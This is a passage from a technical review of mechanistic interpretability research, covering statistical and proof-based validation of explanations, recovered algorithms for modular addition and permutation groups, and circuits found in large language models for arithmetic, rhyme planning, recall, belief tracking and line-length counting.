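*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found regions of its brain that seemed to respond.

The equivalent check in interpretability is to run the whole analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that twenty random networks can be enough. If the trained network scores higher than all twenty, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, just under 5 per cent. This check would catch readable latents that appear equally often in untrained transformers, but it wouldn't help choose between two explanations of the same trained network.

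For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure mistakes. An explanation *e* then has the average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big],$$

where *q* is a question such as "what would the output be if this head had that value?" and *D* measures the difference between the answers. If several explanations share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them or ask more discriminating questions.

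Another good check in the toy network is to flip one part and keep the others the same. Flipping either *v*₁ or *v*₂ reverses the network's answer. The circuit with only *v*₁ fails to predict the effect of flipping *v*₂, and the circuit with *v*₂ and *v*₄ fails to predict the effect of flipping *v*₁. Both circuits can produce the right output, but neither describes how the whole network produces it.

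Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits even among small, faithful ones, so choosing the simplest explanation may not leave only one. Another possible remedy is to accept any explanation that helps to predict or control the model, even if it isn't unique. This is reasonable for steering a model on familiar inputs but less satisfactory for recovering a program, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on new ones.

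### Proofs instead of samples

All the experiments so far use a sample of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) instead uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy for it. The models studied were small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

A model that takes lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has about 17 million possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this requires no understanding of how the model works and soon becomes impossible for longer lists. Suppose a researcher has found that an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it. The researcher can then construct a proof by comparing the attention scores for the 64 × 64 pairs of values and checking the copying separately, without running every list.

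The proof must still allow for the worst effect of anything the explanation leaves out, so a vague or mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models and found that shorter proofs went with more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights, which each have little effect. The proof must allow for all of them adding up in the worst way, and this problem gets worse as models grow.

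Hadad and colleagues use proofs to choose the circuit itself. They require it to stay close to the full model for every input *z* in a continuous region *Z*:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_M(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in Z.$$

One way to check a recovered circuit is to join it and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then use software that can prove limits on the larger network's outputs. It is also possible to prove that the circuit works for any replacement values within a given range in the parts of the network outside it, which removes the need to choose one kind of ablation.

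In an image classifier, a search that checked circuits only on sampled images took under a second and found circuits with 16 filters on average. Only 46.5 per cent of these circuits stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to the images. A version of the search that used proofs took about 50 minutes and kept 19 filters, and all of its circuits stayed within the tolerance. On three other image tasks, between 9.5 and 27.6 per cent of the circuits found using only sampled images stayed within it.

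These proofs are much stronger evidence about outputs than samples are, but they don't rule out competing explanations. In the toy network, one could prove that both circuits are right on every input.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Searching for the best circuit is hard even with a perfect test. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so there are 2^32,000 possible sets of edges. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the search are intractable under standard assumptions, even for simple networks without attention. For some versions, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

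How hard the search is depends on what "minimal" means. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four versions:

| Version | Requirement | Toy example | Tests for *n* parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one part breaks the circuit | all six parts | about log *n* |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ | up to about *n*² |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ | about *n*, under a condition |
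| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit is smaller | *v*₁ | no efficient general method |

By these figures, the first three versions take roughly 15, a billion and 32,000 tests for GPT-2's edges. The third requires that adding parts never breaks a working circuit. This condition fails in the toy network, where *v*₁ works alone but *v*₁ with *v*₂ does not. It also seems to fail for the indirect object circuit, whose faithfulness sometimes rises when edges are removed, probably because some heads make the right answer less likely.

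If a circuit is proven to work for every replacement value in a suitable range for the parts outside it, adding one of those parts can't break it. Adding a part only fixes that part at its real value, which the proof already covers. A simple search that removes one part at a time will therefore end at a subset-minimal circuit, meaning that no smaller subset of its parts also works.

Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuit by first finding small groups of parts whose joint removal always breaks the behaviour. Any working circuit must include at least one part from each group, which sets a lower limit on its size. In some runs, the simple search had already found a circuit of that size, so no smaller one exists. All these experiments used small image classifiers, and the proof software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

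## Which algorithms have been recovered from small networks?

The most complete recoveries come from small networks trained on a single mathematical task. The best-studied task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 gives 37.

### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon memorised those sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became nearly perfect on the unseen sums, a delayed jump known as grokking. Memorising answers couldn't produce this, so the researchers looked for the method the network was using.

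The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The network then adds the angles of its two inputs. If these angles are θ and φ, it uses the identity

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

and a similar one for the sine. The output score of each candidate answer *c* is approximately

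$$\text{Logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where αₖ is the weight on each frequency. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1.

This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To compute 100 + 50 on the first circle, it adds 140.2 degrees and 70.1 degrees. The total is 210.3 degrees, which is where 37 sits. But 45 sits at 207.1 degrees, so this circle hardly separates the two answers, and the network needs the others. With equal weights, the scores are:

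| Frequency | 37 (correct) | 38 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| **Total** | **5.00** | **−1.97** | **1.40** |

The weights fit this account closely. The embedding could have used any of 56 frequencies, but only six were strongly present, and later layers used five of them. The matrix that turns MLP activations into output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the sines and cosines of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*) accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations along these directions. The formula for the output scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in those scores.

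Ablation results were consistent with the weights. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously hurt performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and accuracy didn't change. They could see the algorithm develop during training, because the network's performance using only the five frequencies began to improve well before its accuracy on unseen sums jumped.

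This is strong evidence that the network represents the angle of *a* + *b* and uses it to choose the answer. The evidence for how it computes that angle is weaker. The identity requires multiplying cosines, but an MLP neuron only adds its inputs and cuts off negative values. Later work revised the explanation of this step.

### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer like Nanda and colleagues' model, whose method Zhong's team called the clock. The other's attention was fixed to give both inputs equal weight, so it couldn't help with multiplication. This second model still learned to represent numbers as points on circles, but it seemed to use the midpoint between the two inputs' points instead of their combined angle.

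On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 3 and 8 + 8 both give 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 8 and 8 is 8 itself, directly opposite 2. Both midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, and so is the midpoint of any other pair that adds up to 4. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. In general, the midpoint is

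$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The vector on the right has half the angle the network needs, and the factor in front can flip it to the opposite side. Absolute values fix both problems, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* and doesn't change when *t* moves by half a turn. Two neurons can compute an absolute value by passing on the positive and negative parts separately. The output score from one circle is then approximately

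$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The second factor is the clock's formula. The first makes the score depend on how far apart the inputs are, and it is zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the dial, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another. The fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

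Nanda and colleagues' ablations couldn't have distinguished the two algorithms, because both use circles with a few frequencies and removing a frequency damages either one. Zhong and colleagues tested predictions that differ between the algorithms. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in its output scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. They also measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means no dependence. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

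The two algorithms don't account for all the trained networks. In Zhong and colleagues' main experiments, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these.

### A single description of both

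In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one strategy. This strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both sets.

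A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets of this kind, but placing the numbers on a circle can group them in nearly the same way. On the circle with frequency 14, the neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45. A neuron that responds to that part of the circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers about eight apart, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Other frequencies give other groups, and the right answer is in all of them.

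This account correctly predicts that networks with learned embeddings need few frequencies, and that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the researchers' formula gives a 90 per cent probability that six random frequencies are enough for the correct answer to lead every other answer by at least 0.6. But the strategy doesn't specify how the weights carry it out so, unlike the pizza formula, it doesn't show whether opposite numbers are hard for a particular network.

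Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claiming that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it doesn't arise in practice. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to the MLP neurons for one frequency should trace out a circle. The researchers examined Zhong and colleagues' own clock and pizza networks and found a filled disc in both, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and found that the ordinary and fixed-attention transformers had nearly the same distribution of neurons.

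The two kinds of transformer are still not identical. Their averages differed clearly on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how sensitive the output is to each input, although individual networks overlapped. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also responded directly to *a* + *b*, so attention seems to contribute a little multiplication. Every revision of the explanation has kept the circles, the small set of frequencies and the cosine that selects the answer. The revisions changed the step in between, which the original tests had constrained least.

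### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five items, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, to output the combined reordering, but came to different conclusions about how the network worked.

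Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, describes the elements of a group as matrices, so that combining two elements means multiplying their matrices. Matrices that can't be split into smaller independent blocks form an irreducible representation. For modular addition, these are the rotations of a circle at each frequency. For five items, one has a single number that is 1 or −1, and another, called the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. If ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, the proposed algorithm looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by

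$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and *c*⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes *c*. The trace is largest when *c* is the correct answer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the representation with a single number. On their account, the neurons ask simpler questions, such as whether the combined reordering moves the item in place 1 to place 5. The first reordering moves that item to some place *j*, so the answer is yes only if the second moves the item in place *j* to place 5. A neuron can check this by addition:

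1. It gives the first reordering a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the item in place 1 goes.
2. It gives the second reordering one of the same values with the opposite sign, depending on which place supplies the item in place 5.
3. It adds the two values, which cancel exactly when the places match.

The neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect the remaining mismatches. The reorderings that move the item in place 1 to place 5 form a coset. Five items give 25 cosets of this kind, one for each pair of starting and ending places, and knowing which of them contain a reordering is enough to identify it. The networks also used other kinds of cosets.

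The two accounts are hard to tell apart because the algorithms they describe can produce the same output scores. In the standard representation, the trace equals the number of places where the proposed answer agrees with the correct one, minus 1. A network that computes the answers to the 25 questions and counts the agreements therefore produces the same pattern of scores without multiplying any matrices.

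| Test | Result | Expected from matrix multiplication? | Expected from cosets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare output scores with traces | two representations account for 84.8 per cent of the variance | yes | yes |
| Remove the standard representation of the combined reordering from the neurons | loss rises from 0.000002 to 7.55 | yes | yes |
| Check whether neuron inputs are constant on cosets | nearly constant for most neurons | no | yes |
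| Replace each neuron's cut-off with an absolute value | loss falls from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | no | yes |

Chughtai and colleagues ran the first two tests, and Stander and colleagues ran the last two. The ablation couldn't settle the question because the information about these cosets lies in the same directions as the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues had also extracted the matrix for the combined reordering from the neurons almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that the network calculated it by multiplying two others. The absolute-value test was much more informative, since few other explanations would lead anyone to expect a network to improve when its nonlinearity is replaced without retraining.

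### An attempt to reconcile them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The representation's matrices are present, but each network applies them to a finite set of vectors, which they merely shuffle. In the standard representation, these can be five evenly spaced vectors, one for each item. If *B* is the set and *v* a fixed vector, the score of a candidate *z* for inputs *x* and *y* is a sum of terms of the form

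$$-\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v^{\top}(b-b')\big].$$

Each pair of vectors has one or more neurons of its own. For the correct answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity. The product of *b* and *b′* is then largest when they are the same vector, but the ReLU factor is zero in that case. The correct answer therefore does not receive the largest penalties.

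On this view, both earlier accounts are partly right. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) states that a full matrix distinguishes all group elements except those that share the same matrix, while the movement of one vector distinguishes only cosets. With five items, knowing where one of the five vectors goes narrows the 120 possible reorderings to 24.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a compact proof of a network's minimum accuracy. The proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and it ran three times faster than checking every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This is good evidence that their explanation is more complete, but it may still omit something about the other networks, which had weaker guarantees. Alternatively, the proofs may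 set the minimum accuracy of those networks lower than necessary.

### What made these recoveries possible

Each network had only one task, so researchers could assume that almost every part served that task or was noise. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also removed much of what the network had memorised. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a part that looks like noise in one task may be essential to another.

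The researchers could also run a network on every possible input and check any formula against all the outputs. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 inputs, and combining two reorderings of five items has 14,400. They could train hundreds of these networks to see whether a finding was typical. Language models have far too many possible inputs to run them all, and large ones cost far too much to train hundreds of times.

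The mathematics is the hardest condition to replace. Researchers knew about Fourier analysis and representation theory before they opened the networks, but they still had to choose the right tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained on multiplication modulo 113 adds angles, as networks trained on addition do. Its algorithm had seemed messier because the weights used every frequency when analysed with the Fourier transform for addition. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Arranging the numbers by exponent made the weights sparse and revealed the addition of angles.

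Mathematics can now also predict some of what training will produce. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that ablations can show a network needs its frequencies but not why training produced them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights, which helps explain why networks trained on the same sums end up with different sets of frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs and that the network trains on every pair, so it doesn't apply directly to the networks in the dispute.

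Stander and colleagues found it difficult to recover the algorithm even from a small network, with access to every input and centuries of group theory to draw on. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a model should decide whether to refuse a request or which character in a story is lying. Arithmetic is an exception, and researchers have found trigonometric addition in language models too. For most other behaviour, they have to discover the right units and the algorithm at the same time.

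## Which algorithms have been found in large language models?

In large language models too, researchers have studied arithmetic more closely than almost any other task. Three teams have explained how these models add, and their explanations look quite different. The sum 36 + 59 illustrates what each team claims.

### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the answer. Latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to one for "the sum is near 92". A parallel path computes the last digit. A latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates another for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

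The "6 plus 9" latent works like an entry in an addition table. The model needs some step of this kind because a single latent that reads the two digits can't, for example, respond to every pair that sums to 5 and to no other pair. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both push the latent's total input above its threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must do so too, because these two pairs together contain the same four contributions.

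The two paths are partly independent. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer to 98, which still has the right tens digit. The "6 plus 9" latent is also active outside arithmetic problems, for example when Haiku predicts the year of a journal's 36th volume by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a "9 plus 9" latent, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

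Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models store numbers. They studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and approximated the activation for a number *a* with nine terms:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

As *a* increases, the activation moves steadily along a line while going round four circles, so it traces a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add the angles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition.

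| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The linear term can separate 95 from 195. In GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers' helices to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into output scores.

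Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the nine terms by running the model on a sum with a different first number, then patching in their approximation of the original number's activation. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. They couldn't determine how the MLPs combine the two angles, which was also the weakest part of the original explanation of modular addition.

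Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons. They found that most of the important ones follow simple rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of all the answers that fit their rule. Three invented neurons show how this could be enough for 36 + 59:

| Rule | 85 | 90 | 93 | 95 |
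|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is from 90 to 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sum is a multiple of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The sum is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **3** |

No single neuron identifies 95, but 95 gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of answers. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell less.

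### Do the accounts conflict?

The accounts don't simply describe different models, because two of the teams both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They do describe different units.

| Account | Inputs tested | How much it explains | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel paths, in Haiku | one sum traced in detail; latents plotted on all 10,000 pairs from 0 to 99 | suppressing groups of latents mostly had the expected effects | how the model recognises that it should add |
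| Helix, mainly in GPT-J | pairs from 0 to 99 that the model adds correctly | formulas for the important neurons gave about 75 per cent of the performance of their real values | how the angles are combined |
| Heuristics, mainly in Llama3-8B | 100 correctly answered prompts for each of four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 | rules fitted 91 per cent of the important neurons | the other neurons, and why some don't respond to sums that fit their rule |

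Much of the apparent conflict comes from these different units. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 a heuristic, but the same neuron also responds to one angle on the circle with period 10. Haiku's last-digit path does the same job as that circle. Haiku's rough-size path resembles the circle with period 100, on which neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart.

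Researchers still disagree about whether these pieces amount to an algorithm. A complete set of rules about sizes and remainders would give the right answer to every sum in its range, even if no single rule did, but the sets in real models have gaps. GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 wrong, and Nikankin and colleagues found that the relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on problems that Llama3-8B got wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The evidence fits an imperfect version of the clock, built from many neurons and supplemented by other rules.

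The work on GPT-J and Llama gives circuits for a task template, while the work on Haiku gives something closer to a graph for one prompt, extended by plots of other sums. None of these results is a general program for addition, because the methods these models use depend on each number being a single token. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits, so it must need another mechanism to combine them.

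None of the accounts includes a carried 1, which may be why the methods in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark couldn't reliably find one in Llama-3.1 8B. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carry, but the graph for its answer contained the same two paths as before.

### Months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a language model has a general method of addition. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B is asked "what month is six months after August?", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this rather than rotate August by six places, even though earlier work had found that the model arranges the months around a circle.

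The researchers showed this by copying activations between tasks. They trained a method to find the directions that hold the answer at layer 18, then copied the activation along those directions from "6+8=" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about August into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after copying, although they would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

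The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, contribute to sums of plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into clusters that each compute the sum for a circle with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This connects individual neurons to the helix much more directly than earlier studies. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the result as a general circuit made of parallel computations that are ambiguous unless combined.

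The circuit also explains some errors. Llama answers 82 per cent of the month questions correctly when the interval is at most a year, and most of its mistakes involve passing December. On month questions that the model got wrong, 63 per cent of the copying experiments still produced the correct sum, so the model often fails when it converts the sum to a month. The account is incomplete, though. The researchers had to make the circles' contribution ten times its normal size to change answers by moving the activation around them, which suggests that later layers also use other information. The circuit covers four task templates, which makes it more general than most.

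### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found that the language model Haiku sometimes selects possible rhymes before it writes a line of verse, even though it produces only one token at a time. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" latent changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". Changing the latents at any token other than the line break had no effect on the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated a latent for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

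The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed the others, or Haiku may not always plan. The result is a graph for one prompt, plus an unusually good causal test on other poems. It doesn't explain how Haiku chooses between candidate words or constructs a sentence that leads to one of them.

Newer work suggests that many models don't plan in this way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. Five attention heads carry the information from the end of the first line to the line break, and patching only the path through them produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time.

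In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect. These models rely on the last word of the first line throughout. In the largest models of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information there. *Where's the Plan?* used only five pairs of prompts for its main patching results, and changing a rhyme sound is weaker evidence of planning than changing a specific word. Still, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also found that the larger Qwen-3 models do little planning at the start of the second line, and that latents for the approaching end of the line become active about halfway through it.

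### Two-step recall

Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues' graph contains two routes to this answer. One is a memorised link between the two cities. In the other, "Dallas" activates latents for Texas, which combine with latents for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers instead replaced the Texas latents with California latents, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model only has a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

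The experiment shows that the Texas step can control the answer, but not how much the model normally depends on it. Replacing Texas with some places that aren't US states required stronger interventions. The recovered graph covers one prompt, although the replacements suggest that the same route works for other places.

### Tracking who believes what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers as follows:

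1. It tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup next to the tag for the drink.
3. At the end of the question, it uses the tags for Carla and the cup to find the matching drink's tag, "second drink".
4. It uses that tag to find the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model copies a tag to two places, and an attention head later matches the copies and retrieves the information stored beside one of them.

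To test this, they used another story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle. They copied the activation at the final position from this story into the original one.

| Layer of the copied activation | What it should contain | Answer to the original question |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | "first drink" | beer |
| after 56 | "tea" | tea |

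"Beer" is wrong for both stories, but the account predicts it because beer is the first drink in the original story. Few other explanations would predict it.

If the story says that Carla can see Bob, a further lookback between layers 24 and 31 adds Bob's information to what Carla knows. It probably fetches Bob's tag, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to establish this.

Each test used 80 stories that the model answered correctly, and the "tea" result held in all 80. The team found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. They also wrote their account as pseudocode, which makes it more readable than most circuits. However, the pseudocode still describes a circuit for a task template, and it doesn't specify what the model does with ten characters. It also doesn't specify how the model makes mistakes, since the tests left out stories that the model got wrong.

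### Counting characters

When text has a fixed width, a model must predict where each line ends, although its input is tokens without character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Haiku does this. Suppose the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

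Haiku first estimates the number of characters in the current line. Attention heads in the first two layers effectively multiply the number of tokens by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for long and short tokens. The model stores the estimate as a position along a curve in six dimensions. Ten latents each cover part of this curve. For example, one is active when the count is about 35 to 55, and another when it is about 45 to 65.

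Other heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve at earlier line breaks. Their query and key matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances.

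Near the end of the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary the researchers calculated ranked a place with a line break above one without 91 per cent of the time.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, and substituting a different count changed where the model broke the line. The researchers also used the mechanism to find a new kind of error. Some of the counting heads attend to the symbols "@@" in records of software changes. Inserting "@@" into the text about aluminum diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line-break prediction, even though the line's length stayed the same.

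Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Haiku combines earlier lines of different lengths, deals with uncertain counts, or handles words made of several tokens. They recovered a circuit for a task template, but it is closer to a program than the other findings in Haiku because the comparison works for any width in the tested range of 15 to 150 characters.

The team needed dictionary learning to get this result. They had first tried probes and patching alone, but were looking for the wrong quantities. The latents led them to the right ones, although the curve then gave a much simpler description than the latents and their many connections.

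### How often tracing succeeds

These examples are not a representative sample of what happens inside language models. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is their own rough judgement of a method they developed. They published the successes, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

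A readable graph can still be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that seem to represent green and are both active when a model is asked the color of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second latent matters when the model is asked for green's hex code, a way of writing colors as numbers.

In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.7 was given ten groups of similar latents and had to pick out the one in each group that affected the answer. The score was the average rank it gave the correct latent, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only text examples that activate each latent, and 0.355 when it also saw which tokens and later latents each one promotes.

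## Can a trained transformer be turned into code?

People worked out the circuits in large language models largely by hand, and most of those circuits hold only for the prompts or templates the researchers tested. A decompiler would automatically turn a model's weights into a short program that predicts the model's output on any input. This requires a programming language in which a transformer's typical computations can be written in little code.

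### A language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language and called it RASP. A RASP variable holds one value for each token position. The language has no loops that run for longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It has three main kinds of operation:

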